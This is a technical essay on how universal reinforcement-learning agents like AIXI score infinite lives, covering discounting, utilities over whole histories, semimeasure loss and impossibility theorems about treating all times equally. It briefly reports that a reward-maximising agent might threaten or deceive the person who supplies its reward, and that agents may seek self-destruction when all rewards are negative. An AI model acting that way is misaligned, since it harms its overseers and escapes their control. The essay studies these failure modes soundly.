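AIXI's standard weights, 2^(−K(ν)), have infinite entropy. We can number some of the environments 2, 3, 4 and so on. A program can specify n in about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, so environment n has a weight of at least some constant times 1/(n log² n). It therefore contributes at least on the order of 1/(n log n) to the entropy, and these contributions add up to infinity.

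The agent can then run into the old problem. Suppose it wants to identify a hidden number with weights like these and can read the number's binary digits one at a time. One policy reads a digit at every step, and another reads one every thousand steps. Both have infinite expected gain, so the sum can't rank them, even though every possible number has finitely many digits and the agent would learn a finite amount in any actual life.

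The designer could bring back a lifetime or a discount, or change the prior instead. Cohen and colleagues use weights proportional to 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)) for some ε above zero, which makes the prior's entropy finite. With ε = 0.01, an environment whose program is 1,000 bits long gets about a thousandth of its standard weight. As ε approaches zero, the entropy grows without limit. Like the exponent of a power discount, ε is a pure number that someone has to choose, but it determines how much there is to learn rather than how many steps ahead the agent looks.

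Most designers want an agent to use what it learns. Active inference combines information gain with task performance, using a "curiosity coefficient" to set the balance. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) prove that with enough curiosity, such an agent's beliefs converge on the truth and its cumulative regret stays bounded. Too little curiosity can leave its uncertainty unresolved, and too much makes it explore needlessly. The entropy of the prior limits only the information part of this kind of objective. If the agent can earn task rewards forever, their sum still needs a cap, a discount or some other rule about time.

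## The case for utility over whole histories

Most of the proposals so far score a life by adding up what the agent receives at each step, but this sum may not converge if the steps never end. A designer can instead give each complete life a single number, its utility, and have the agent maximise expected utility. This requires an infinite sum only if the utility function contains one.

### From rewards to complete lives

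*Universal agents and utility functions* (Heinisch, 2012) proposed this change to AIXI for reasons that had little to do with time. Suppose AIXI gets a reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button. A clever enough agent could threaten Bob, deceive him or get someone else to push the button, because it maximizes only the reward. Heinisch replaced the rewards with a utility function of the whole sequence of actions and percepts. The sum of rewards is one such function, so the new agent can still pursue any goal that AIXI could. But the designer now has to specify in advance which histories are valuable, whereas a supervisor who hands out rewards can judge events as they happen.

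Heinisch kept AIXI's moving cut-off, so that at step k the agent considers histories only up to some later step mₖ. She called this "a very problematic assumption", and a commenter warned that an agent that lives forever but looks only a limited distance ahead would make "infinitely large mistakes". A cut-off suits utility functions even less than rewards, because the rewards up to step mₖ are at least part of the total, while a utility function defined on complete histories assigns no value to a partial one.

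That was why Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, removed the cut-off. An agent whose utility depends only on what it does and sees can raise that utility by tampering with its own percepts. Mennen therefore made utility depend on the agent's actions and the program that runs the world, which together determine everything that happens, including events the agent never observes. Like AIXI, the agent averages over all the programs that fit its history.

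### When a best policy exists

Without a cut-off, there may be no best policy. Mennen's example restates Hutter's reward of (k − 1)/k as a utility function. A life in which the agent first does b at step n has utility 1 − 1/n, and a life in which it only ever does a has utility 0. As before, the agent always waits and gets a utility of 0.

This form shows that the problem comes from a jump in the utility function, not from infinite sums, since every life has a utility between 0 and 1. The later the agent first does b, the longer its life matches the one in which it never does b. Its utility approaches 1 as the first b is delayed, but is 0 if the agent never does b.

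Mennen excluded such jumps by assuming that utility is continuous, meaning that when lives agree with a given life for longer and longer, their utilities converge to the utility of that life. Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, and Hutter based a general theory on the same property in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They consider all the lives, finite or infinite, that share the first n steps of a given infinite life. As n grows, the highest and lowest utilities in this group must both approach the utility of the given life. The harmonic sum of rewards between 0 and 1 satisfies this condition, since the utilities of lives that share n steps can differ by at most 1/(n + 1).

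Their utility-based AIXI follows the policy π that maximises

V(π) = E[u(h)],

where u is a continuous, non-negative utility function and h is the complete life that π leads to under the universal mixture. The function u applies to the whole life at every age, so the agent has no reason to depart from its original plan. A policy that is optimal at the start stays optimal, except after histories to which the agent gave probability zero.

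An optimal policy exists for every such u, provided there are finitely many actions and percepts. The proof resembles the one Lattimore and Hutter gave for discounted sums:

1. List policies whose values get closer and closer to the best achievable value.
2. Infinitely many policies on the list must share the same first action. Infinitely many of those must also respond in the same way to every percept that could follow, and so on. These shared choices define a new policy, which agrees with policies on the list for as many steps as we like.
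3. Since u is continuous, lives that share enough steps have nearly the same utility. The new policy therefore has nearly the same value as the policies it agrees with, and that value approaches the best achievable one.

In Mennen's example, the first policy on the list does b at step 100, the next at step 1,000, and so on, while the new policy never does b. The third step fails because the utility function is discontinuous.

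For designers who reject the continuity condition, Mennen offers a fallback. At step 1 the agent chooses a small number ε, picks any policy whose value is within ε of the best achievable, and follows it forever. The agent must commit to one policy because, if it picked a new one at every step, it could always pick one that waits a little longer.

Continuity is sufficient for an optimal policy but not necessary, as a few simple utility functions show.

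| Utility of a complete life | Bounded | Continuous | Optimal policy in every environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic sum of rewards between 0 and 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long-run average of those rewards | Yes | No | No |
| 1 if the agent ever reaches a goal, otherwise 0 | Yes | No | No |
| 1 if a disaster never happens, otherwise 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of steps before the first disaster | No | No | No |

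If an agent has one attempt at reaching a goal, and an attempt at step k succeeds with probability (k − 1)/k, no policy is optimal because waiting another step always improves the chance of success. An optimal policy does exist for avoiding a disaster, because the chance of having avoided it for n steps can only fall as n grows. We can build this policy as before, from a sequence of policies whose chances of avoiding the disaster forever approach the best possible chance. For each n, the new policy avoids the disaster for n steps with at least that best chance, so it also avoids it forever with at least that chance.

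An agent with this utility treats a disaster at step 10 the same as one at step 10 million, without a discount or a cut-off. But it distinguishes very little. If every step carries an unavoidable one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a disaster is certain to happen eventually, so every policy scores 0 and the agent has no reason to delay it. Continuous utilities avoid this kind of all-or-nothing scoring of infinite histories, but only by limiting how much the distant future can matter.

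### What the missing probability means

To compute an expected utility, the agent needs a probability for every complete life, and AIXI's beliefs don't quite provide one because of semimeasure loss. AIXI's mixture includes programs that stop predicting, and no algorithm can identify and remove all of them, because that would require solving the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops). Suppose the mixture gives a history a probability of 0.40 and its two possible continuations probabilities of 0.25 and 0.12. The remaining 0.03 is the semimeasure loss at that point. Defining utility on complete lives requires an explicit decision about what this 0.03 stands for, which a sum of rewards leaves implicit.

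One answer is that the agent dies with probability 0.03. The history then counts as a complete life that ended early, and the designer has to say how good it was. In *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth traces his interest in the subject to a small technical difference between two definitions of value. The recursive definition counts every reward the agent collects before its life ends. The older, iterative definition counts only lives that last to step m and then lets m go to infinity, so a life that ends contributes nothing, however good it was.

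Continuity favours the recursive definition. If utility is continuous, a life that ends at step 10,000 must have a utility close to that of lives that match it up to that step and then continue, so a designer can't use a continuous utility to make death equally bad at every age.

The other answer is that the agent doesn't know what happens next. Its life continues, but some of its hypotheses make no further predictions. Wyeth and Hutter represent this ignorance by a credal set, a collection of probability distributions that the agent doesn't choose between. Each distribution gives every event at least as much probability as the mixture did, and divides the missing 0.03 differently among the possible continuations.

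The agent then needs a rule for evaluating a policy under many distributions at once. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative utility is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, over all levels b from 0 upwards,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the agent's beliefs give to a utility of at least b. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 with probability 0.5 and 4 with probability 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 is missing. Suppose also that no possible continuation has a utility below 2. The agent is then certain of reaching every level up to 2, reaches the levels from 2 to 4 with probability 0.8, and reaches those from 4 to 10 with probability 0.5. The integral is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.5 = 6.6.

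We get the same number by giving the missing probability to the worst continuation: 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.6. The Choquet value is always the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the credal set, so an agent that maximises it chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility.

Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify such pessimism. They find that the Choquet value is easier to approximate by computation than some values based on death, but this doesn't make it the right objective. A third approach, Solomonoff normalisation, ignores the hypotheses that have stopped and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. In the example, that gives 6.2/0.8 = 7.75. Wyeth and Hutter see no standard way of redistributing the missing probability, and suggest looking for a normalisation with a philosophical justification.

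### The perilous environment

The choice between these readings can change what an agent does. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction stops before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has discount weight 2^(−t).

An agent that always takes action 1 has value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward of step t only if it gets through all t steps, which has probability 2^(−t). On the standard recursive definition, its value is therefore

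2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

and action 1 is better.

The Choquet integral gives a different result. Every reward in this environment is 1 or 2, so the worst that can follow the stop is a reward of 1 at every later step. The agent that always takes action 2 therefore gets at least 1 per step, which is worth 1 in total. It also gets an extra 1 at each step it gets through, which adds 1/3. The total is 4/3, which is enough to reverse the choice, though Wyeth and Hutter note only that the value is higher than 2/3.

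| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Death, with 1 subtracted from every reward | 0 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Ignorance, lowest possible reward 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Ignorance, lowest possible reward 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If a reward of 0 is possible in principle, the worst continuation gives no reward, and the Choquet value drops to 2/3, the recursive value. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value of the discounted sum equals the recursive value whenever the possible rewards are non-negative and include 0. For such rewards, an agent that fears death behaves like one that assumes the worst about an unknown future. Oddly, adding 0 to the list of possible rewards can change the agent's choice even if the environment never gives that reward.

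Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, but under the death reading it can change them. In the perilous environment, subtracting 1 makes the agent switch from action 1 to action 2. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that missing probability has the same effect on value as a state the agent can never leave, in which it receives a reward of 0 forever. That reward stays at 0 when the others are lowered, which is why the agent's preferences can change. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because death is then the worst outcome, and seeks it if all rewards are negative, because death is then the best.

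Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that a designer could exploit this by building an agent that destroys itself once it is capable enough to do so, although they recognise that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous. With a utility over whole histories, the designer has to deliberately choose the value of a life cut short, because otherwise the reward scale's arbitrary zero point will determine it. Under the Choquet integral the zero point doesn't matter, since subtracting 1 from every reward also subtracts 1 from the worst continuation.

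### Whether a chance of death can replace a discount

AIXI might not need a discount if it believes it could die. An agent that always takes action 2 in the perilous environment has a finite expected total reward without one, because 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2. A constant risk of death acts like a geometric discount, as Fedus and colleagues showed. The semimeasure loss comes from the mixture itself, so if the discount were based on that loss, the designer would have no time parameter to choose.

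An undiscounted sum of rewards cannot rank policies under the universal mixture, because every policy's expected sum is infinite. The mixture includes an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, whatever the agent does. This environment has a short program and a positive weight. Even if that weight were only one in a billion, the environment would contribute an infinite amount to the expected sum, and missing probability elsewhere in the mixture cannot change that.

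Experience makes matters worse, because an agent that keeps surviving assigns death a lower and lower probability. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with a safe one that gives the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills the agent. Each time the agent survives a risk, it shifts weight from the risky environment to the safe one. Only the agent's death could count as evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't update its beliefs after it dies.

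Suppose the true risk of death is 1% at every step, and the agent starts out giving equal weight to this environment and an otherwise identical one with no risk of death.

| Steps survived | Probability of the risky environment | Believed chance of dying at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 27% | 0.27% |
| 500 | 0.65% | 0.0065% |
| 1,000 | 0.0043% | 0.00004% |

The agent is in as much danger at step 1,000 as it was at the start. At step 1, it assigns probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99ᵗ to being alive at any later step t. This never falls below one half, so these probabilities have an infinite sum when used as discount weights.

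For AIXI itself, Martin and colleagues prove that if the agent keeps surviving, however unlikely that is, its estimated chance of death on the path it actually follows shrinks to zero, whatever the true risk. The agent comes to believe that it will live forever, but it can still believe that other actions would kill it. If one action is safe and another means jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so it never gathers evidence that jumping is harmless.

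The missing probability depends on which programs happen to stop producing output, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth says that he doesn't think the death interpretation "has been sufficiently justified". A designer who wants an agent to account for mortality would do better to rely on hypotheses in which machines break down, which the agent can test by observing other machines.

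### Why the utility must be bounded

An agent that scores complete lives doesn't have to add up rewards within a life, but it still has to add up utilities across all the environments it considers possible, and that sum can also be infinite. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, studied an agent that makes a single choice in an unknown computable world. He proved that when the agent's utility function is computable, expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

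De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that interact with an environment forever. He assumes that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and that a program can compute a lower bound for each of these probabilities. He also assumes that utility depends on the infinite sequence of percepts, and that a program can find finite sequences that guarantee a utility above any given level. The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

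The proof works because short programs can describe enormous numbers:

1. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before it halts. For every function that a program can compute, B(n) exceeds that function infinitely often.
2. For each program that prints a number, construct an environment that repeats every percept the agent has received so far and then supplies percepts worth at least that number.
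3. The probabilities of these environments shrink no faster than some computable function allows. B(n) outruns that function infinitely often, so there are infinitely many environments whose probability multiplied by their utility is at least 1.
4. A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 can't converge to a finite value.

More observations don't solve the problem, because the environments in the second step agree with everything the agent has seen. The problem remains even if each environment offers only a finite utility, as all of these can. Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward avoids it because the same limit of 1 applies to every environment.

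The theorem rules out some objectives that look modest. Suppose an agent receives a 1 on every good day and a 0 on every bad one, and its utility is the number of good days before the first bad one. Heinisch points out that expected utility is always finite when there are finitely many percepts, which is true with her cut-off because there are then finitely many histories. Without the cut-off, the expectation can diverge even with two percepts. De Blanc's environments make the expected number of good days infinite whether the agent works carefully or idles, so it can't prefer careful work.

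This result does not apply to continuous utilities, because with finitely many actions and percepts every continuous utility is bounded. If one were unbounded, we could list lives with utilities above 1, 2, 3 and so on. Infinitely many of them would share their first step, infinitely many of those would share their second, and so on. These shared steps would form a life such that, for every n, the lives that share its first n steps include some with arbitrarily high utility. That contradicts continuity. The converse is false, since Mennen's utility is bounded but not continuous.

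De Blanc lists several alternatives to bounding the utility. The agent could consider fewer environments, but it would then be certain that some computable worlds are impossible. Its utility could be an uncomputable function. For example, de Blanc says that if the utility of a sequence of percepts is its Kolmogorov complexity, the expectation is finite even though the utility is unbounded. It's hard to see why anyone would want an agent with that goal. The utility could also depend on the world itself instead of the agent's percepts, as in Mennen's version. De Blanc's proof doesn't cover that case, but Mennen still assumes a bounded utility because the expected utility might not converge otherwise.

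Heinisch suggested keeping unbounded utilities and measuring them in the Levi-Civita field, a larger number system that includes infinite and infinitely small quantities and can rank one infinite utility above another. This doesn't make de Blanc's sum converge, because a series in any ordered number system converges only if its terms shrink to zero, and infinitely many of these terms are at least 1. De Blanc thinks a bounded utility is probably the simplest remedy. But an agent with a bounded utility can't keep valuing each additional good day equally. If a thousand good days are worth 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, all the days after them can add at most 0.1.

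## Whether every well-behaved scheme still discounts

A utility function over whole histories has no explicit discount rate or cut-off date. To guarantee an optimal policy, though, Wyeth and Hutter require it to be continuous, which means that histories that match for long enough have nearly the same utility. When there are finitely many actions and percepts, this condition implies a horizon and a discount function. A designer can avoid both by giving up continuity, but then has to give up something else, and economists who study fairness between generations have worked out much of what that is.

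### The horizon in a continuous utility

Take any finite history and consider all the infinite lives that begin with it. The stake after that history is the gap between the highest and lowest utilities among those lives. It can't grow as the history gets longer, because each new step only rules lives out. Continuity means that the stake shrinks to zero along every single life. With finitely many actions and percepts, there is also one schedule that covers all lives at once:

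1. Pick a small number ε, and suppose that for every n, some history of n steps still has a stake above ε.
2. As in the last section's proof that continuous utilities are bounded, the steps that infinitely many of these histories share form an infinite life.
3. However far we follow this life, the stake is still above ε, because some longer history with the same beginning has a stake above ε.
4. But the stake must shrink to zero along every life, so the supposition was wrong.

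For every ε > 0, there is therefore an n such that nothing the agent does or sees after step n can change its utility by more than ε. This is the uniform continuity of a continuous function on a compact space. The utility function determines n, without anyone choosing it. For a harmonic sum of rewards between 0 and 1, events after step n can change utility by at most 1/(n + 1), which falls to 0.01 after 99 steps. With weights of 1/(k ln² k), reaching 0.01 takes about 10⁴³ steps.

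The argument fails if there are infinitely many percepts. Suppose the first percept can be any whole number N, and the agent gets a utility of 1 if it presses a button at step N and 0 otherwise. This utility is continuous, since it is fixed by step N in every life. But N can be larger than any n we pick, so there is no common horizon. With finitely many percepts, N would have to arrive one digit at a time, followed by an end marker, so there would also be a life in which the digits never stop. Lives with a very long N match that life for a long time, so by continuity they must all have nearly the same utility, whether or not the agent presses the button. Real sensors and motors can distinguish only finitely many signals, so the argument applies to any agent we could build.

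This horizon doesn't make an old agent short-sighted. After 10,000 steps, a harmonic agent's remaining stake is about 0.0001, and half of it lies more than 10,000 steps ahead. The stake's small size doesn't affect the agent's choices, which would be the same if we multiplied everything that remains by 10,000. The effective horizon compares the future with what is left, while ε compares it with the whole life.

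The utility still at stake shrinks over time, which matters when the agent compares the far future with something on the scale of its whole life. A new harmonic agent would give up everything after step 10,000 to gain slightly more than 0.0001 utility now. One that only needs to come within 0.01 of the best achievable utility can do anything after step 99.

### Turning a utility into rewards

We can also write any continuous utility as a sum of rewards. Let m(h) be the lowest utility still possible after history h. As the agent's life unfolds, m can only rise, because each step rules out some lives. At each step, give the agent a reward equal to the rise in m. After n steps, these rewards add up to the current m minus its starting value, since everything in between cancels. By continuity, m approaches the utility of the agent's actual life, so

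u(life) = m(start) + r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, with every reward at least 0.

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 − 1/n if the first disaster happens at step n, and 1 if no disaster ever happens. After n safe steps, the worst outcome is a disaster at the next step, so m is n/(n + 1). In the following life, the disaster comes at step 4.

| Step | Event | Lowest utility still possible | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
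| Start | | 0 | |
| 1 | Safe | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Safe | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | Safe | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| 4 | Disaster | 3/4 | 0 |

The rewards are the harmonic weights, 1/(n(n + 1)), and they add up to 3/4, the utility of a disaster at step 4. The designer specified only how much better a late disaster is than an early one, but this determined the discount. A utility of 1 − 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ would have produced rewards that follow a geometric discount with γ = 0.99.

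The total reward cannot exceed the stake at the start, so dividing every reward by that stake keeps the total within Legg and Hutter's cap of 1. A continuous utility is therefore a special case of bounded total reward. Not every bounded total reward is a continuous utility, however. For example, a reward of (k − 1)/k for first acting at step k meets the cap, but the resulting utility isn't continuous.

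The Choquet integral in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* also assigns the missing probability the worst-case utility m(h), but the paper contains no theorem of this kind. For a discounted sum of non-negative rewards that can be 0, m(h) is the discounted reward collected so far, as Wyeth points out in *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, so the construction recovers the original discounted rewards. Wyeth and Hutter note that results relating utilities to rewards typically rely on Markov assumptions, which this construction doesn't need. Their paper is an early conference version without complete proofs, according to *AIXI with general utility functions*, and Wyeth advises most readers to wait for the journal version.

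### Finding the hidden discount function

A sum of shrinking rewards isn't necessarily a discounted sum. Suppose an agent's only job is worth 1/n if finished at step n and nothing if never finished. The construction gives a single reward of 1/n on completion. No discount function can bound these rewards, because discount weights must have a finite sum and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite.

But we can spread the same reward over time. If the agent finishes at step n, it can receive 1/(t(t + 1)) at every step t from n onward. These amounts add up to 1/n. The job's utility is therefore the harmonic discounted sum of an ordinary reward, which is 0 until the job is done and 1 from then on.

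Instalments work for every continuous utility. Let D(n) be the largest stake after any history of n steps, and let the weight of step n be γₙ = D(n − 1) − D(n). These weights are never negative and add up to D(0), which is finite. That is all Leike's definition of a discount function requires, since it even allows the weights to be zero from some step on. Now pay the agent as follows:

1. At each step, add the rise in m to what the agent is owed.
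2. Pay as much of this as possible, but never more than γₙ at step n.
3. Carry the rest over as a debt.

After n steps, the sum of the debt and the remaining stake is at most D(n). This is true at the start, when there is no debt. If a payment clears the debt, only the stake is left, and no stake after n steps is larger than D(n). If a payment reaches the limit instead, it reduces the sum by at least γₙ, which is how much D falls. Since D(n) shrinks to zero, so does the debt, and the agent receives its full utility in the end.

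Each term in the sum is γₙ multiplied by some number between 0 and 1, so every continuous utility is a constant plus a discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1. Conversely, every such sum is continuous, so with finitely many actions and percepts, the two classes of objectives are the same. A designer who replaces a discounted sum with a continuous utility can express many goals more naturally, but is still discounting rewards.

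The equivalence allows rewards that depend on the whole history, and some arrive long after the events they are for. Many continuous utilities therefore do not meet the stricter condition that Bowling and colleagues set for reducing a goal to rewards.

### "Never do X"

All of this depends on continuity, but an optimal policy can sometimes exist without it. For example, utility could be 1 if the agent never does some forbidden action X, and 0 if it ever does. This is the last section's goal of avoiding a disaster, so an optimal policy exists and utility doesn't depend on when a breach happens. The stake stays at 1 for as long as the agent complies, so there is no horizon of any kind.

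The general condition is upper semicontinuity, a one-sided form of continuity. Let M(h) be the highest utility still possible after history h. M never rises over the course of a life, and the condition requires it to converge to that life's utility. For example, if utility is 1 for never doing X and 0 otherwise, M stays at 1 unless the agent does X, at which point it drops to 0.

This guarantees an optimal policy in every environment. The last section's argument about avoiding a disaster still works if we replace the chance of avoiding a disaster for n steps with the expected value of M after n steps. As n grows, this expected value falls to the policy's true value.

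Mennen's example, "Do X, the later the better", fails this condition. An agent that waits forever always has M = 1 but ends up with 0.

The two goals differ in whether we can build them from rewards or penalties. If M falls to a life's utility, that utility equals a constant minus a sum of penalties, where each penalty is a drop in M. If m rises to a life's utility, that utility equals a constant plus a sum of rewards, where each reward is a rise in m.

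| Utility of a complete life | Sum of rewards | Sum of penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic sum of rewards between 0 and 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 if the agent ever reaches a goal, otherwise 0 | Yes | No |
| Do X, the later the better | Yes | No |
| Never do X | No | Yes |
| Long-run average reward | No | No |

A "yes" in the last column guarantees an optimal policy, but one in the middle column does not. A designer can forbid something forever without any preference about time. But if the designer asks for something to happen eventually, and utility is no higher when it happens sooner, then in some environments the agent always does better to wait.

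Wyeth and Hutter think an agent's preferences must be about events at finite times, because "optimal policies to bring about tail events are commonly undefined". Prohibitions are an exception, because an agent never finishes complying with one, but its optimal policy is still well defined.

A designer might also want to count breaches, so that two are worse than one. The utility is then minus the number of breaches, with no discount, and the same argument gives an optimal policy. But if every policy leads to infinitely many breaches, every policy has a value of minus infinity, and the agent has no reason to breach the rule less often. Such ties are hard to avoid when all times have equal weight.

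### Treating all times alike

Economists came to this problem by asking how to compare the welfare of endless generations. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey thought that discounting later people's enjoyment was ethically indefensible. Others later asked whether any ranking of infinite utility streams, with one number per generation, could satisfy two of the axioms behind Jonsson's average overtaking. Equal treatment requires that swapping two generations' utilities leave the stream equally good. Sensitivity, which economists call the Pareto principle, requires that raising one generation's utility make the stream better.

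Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that any ranking that satisfies a short list of plausible axioms, including continuity, must show some impatience. According to Hammond and Stern (2018), Kenneth Arrow accepted, "perhaps rather reluctantly", Koopmans' argument that no satisfactory ranking of a wide enough range of infinite streams can treat all generations equally. Hammond and Stern respond with an objective that treats people equally but lets the size of the population vary and be uncertain. If a generation counts only when it exists, its expected contribution shrinks with its chance of existing, much as later rewards do when γ stands for the chance of survival, but this helps only if the chance shrinks fast enough.

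*The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond, 1965) examines the question under two definitions of closeness. Under the first, two streams are close if they nearly match for a long time, which corresponds to the continuity Wyeth and Hutter require. Equal treatment is then impossible for any agent that prefers some streams to others. Take the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … and any other stream of 0s and 1s. We can make the first match the second for as many steps as we like by rearranging finitely many of the first stream's rewards. Equal treatment means that the rearranging doesn't change the first stream's utility, and continuity means that streams that match for long enough have nearly the same utility. The two streams must therefore have exactly the same utility. Since the second could be any stream of 0s and 1s, all such streams must have the same utility.

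Shinotsuka, in *Equity, continuity, and myopia*, reaches the same conclusion with a more technical definition of continuity, based on the Mackey topology. The only strict preference that satisfies both equity and this kind of continuity is the trivial one, which ranks no option above another.

Diamond's second definition is easier to satisfy. Two streams are close if no single period differs by much, so two streams that differ only in one distant period may be far apart. Long-run average reward is continuous in this sense, because changing every reward by at most 0.01 changes the average by at most 0.01. It also treats all times equally, but it isn't sensitive, since no single reward affects it. Suzumura and Shinotsuka's *On the Possibility of Continuous, Paretian and Egalitarian Evaluation of Infinite Utility* summarises Diamond's result as showing that no ranking can be continuous and sensitive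 while treating generations equally. It also finds an impossibility when continuity is weakened to semicontinuity, equal treatment is replaced with principles that favour more equal distributions, and the ranking need not be complete or transitive.

### Why dropping continuity isn't enough

If continuity causes the trouble, a designer could try giving it up altogether. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, prove that this doesn't help. No function that gives every stream a real number can be sensitive and treat all generations equally, whether it is continuous or not. A short proof works even if every reward is 0 or 1:

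1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a 1 at step n if qₙ is less than r, and a 0 otherwise.
2. Let y(r) be the same stream with one of its 0s changed to a 1. Because the function is sensitive, y(r) has a higher utility than x(r), so there is a gap between the two utilities.
3. If s is greater than r, x(s) has all the 1s of x(r) and infinitely many more. We can swap the added 1 in y(r) with a 0 at one of those places, if it isn't at one already. This leaves the utility of y(r) unchanged, and x(s) is now clearly better, so its utility is higher than that of y(r).
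4. The gaps for different values of r therefore don't overlap, and each contains at least one fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so this is impossible.

The proof requires uncountably many streams. AIXI's mixture meets this requirement because it includes environments with random coin tosses, which can produce any stream. If the agent had to compare only streams that a program can print, there would be countably many, and real numbers could represent any complete ranking of them. The earlier argument from continuity works even then.

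*On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) extends the result to the overtaking criterion, which is sensitive and treats all times equally. No real-valued function can preserve the criterion's ranking of streams, so an agent that compares streams by overtaking can't be maximising any ordinary utility function on them.

Each objective gives up at least one of the three properties.

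| Objective | Equal treatment | Sensitivity | Real number for every stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic discounting | No | Yes | Yes |
| Long-run average reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Never do X | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overtaking | Yes | Yes | No |

"Never do X" gives up sensitivity because a second breach makes no difference. The rearrangement argument shows that some of its ties are unavoidable for any utility that is upper semicontinuous and treats all times equally. Such a utility must rank every stream with infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s among the worst possible, so an agent with this utility can't prefer breaching a rule once every million steps to breaching it every second step.

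### Values that aren't real numbers

Alexander and Pedersen, in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, argue that ties like these come from using real numbers. In their Garden of Eden, the agent gets a reward of 1 at the start, −1 the first time it takes a forbidden action, and 0 otherwise. This is "never do X" again, written as a constant minus a penalty.

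One agent takes the forbidden action with a probability of 1% at every step, and another with a probability of 99%. After ten steps, the first has a 90% chance of not having taken it, while the second has a chance of 10⁻²⁰. But both will eventually take it with probability 1, so both have an expected total reward of 0.

Alexander and Pedersen then design a programming language in which the two agents also tie on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Their version of the measure allows negative rewards, so each environment has a mirror image in which every reward has the opposite sign. An agent that ignores its rewards earns opposite totals in the two environments, and these cancel if the environments have equally long programs. In the special language, the Garden of Eden has a one-bit program, its mirror image has a two-bit program, and every other pair cancels. Each agent's intelligence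 is therefore (1/2 − 1/4) times its value in the Garden, which is 0 for both.

They admit that the language is contrived, but conjecture that similar ties exist in more familiar languages. Finding one would be difficult because the sum that defines the measure is intractable. One objection is that both agents will eventually sin anyway. They reply that nobody runs an agent forever, and that the 1% agent is clearly better over any finite number of steps.

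Their solution is to keep the whole sequence of an agent's expected totals after 1, 2, 3, … steps instead of taking its limit. These sequences serve as hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities as well as infinitesimals, quantities above zero but smaller than every positive real number. To decide which of two sequences is larger, imagine that every step number votes for the sequence that is ahead at that step. A rule called a free ultrafilter specifies which sets of voters count as a majority:

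- A set with no voters is never a majority.
- Adding voters to a majority leaves it a majority.
- For any set of voters, either that set or all the other voters form a majority.
- The voters that two majorities have in common also form a majority.
- No single voter is a majority.

It follows that finitely many voters can never win. The 1% agent is ahead at every step, so it has the higher value, although both values are infinitesimal. Alexander and Pedersen prove that the new measure differs from the old one by at most an infinitesimal, provided that an agent's expected total stays between −1 and 1 after every finite number of steps, not just in the limit.

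The same method gives every stream of bounded rewards a hyperreal total, even if its ordinary sum is infinite. Swapping two rewards changes only finitely many of the running totals, so the hyperreal total stays the same. Raising one reward raises every running total from that step on, so the hyperreal total goes up. The hyperreal total satisfies both equal treatment and sensitivity while ranking every pair of streams. This doesn't contradict Basu and Mitra, because the hyperreal totals aren't real numbers.

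The main drawback is that nobody can write down a free ultrafilter. Logicians have shown that any proof that one exists is non-constructive. Alexander and Pedersen respond that the original measure isn't computable either, and that finite simulations would show the 1% agent ahead, as their measure does. That is a good answer when one agent leads at every step, but in that case we can rank the agents without an ultrafilter.

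When the lead keeps changing, the ultrafilter's ranking is arbitrary. In Jonsson's example, one stream is ahead after every odd step and the other after every even one. The first stream wins if the odd numbers form a majority under the ultrafilter, and the second wins if the even numbers do. Both kinds of ultrafilter exist, and nothing about the agent's task favours one over the other. Using an ultrafilter would replace γ, whose effect on behaviour is understandable, with a choice that no one can fully specify.

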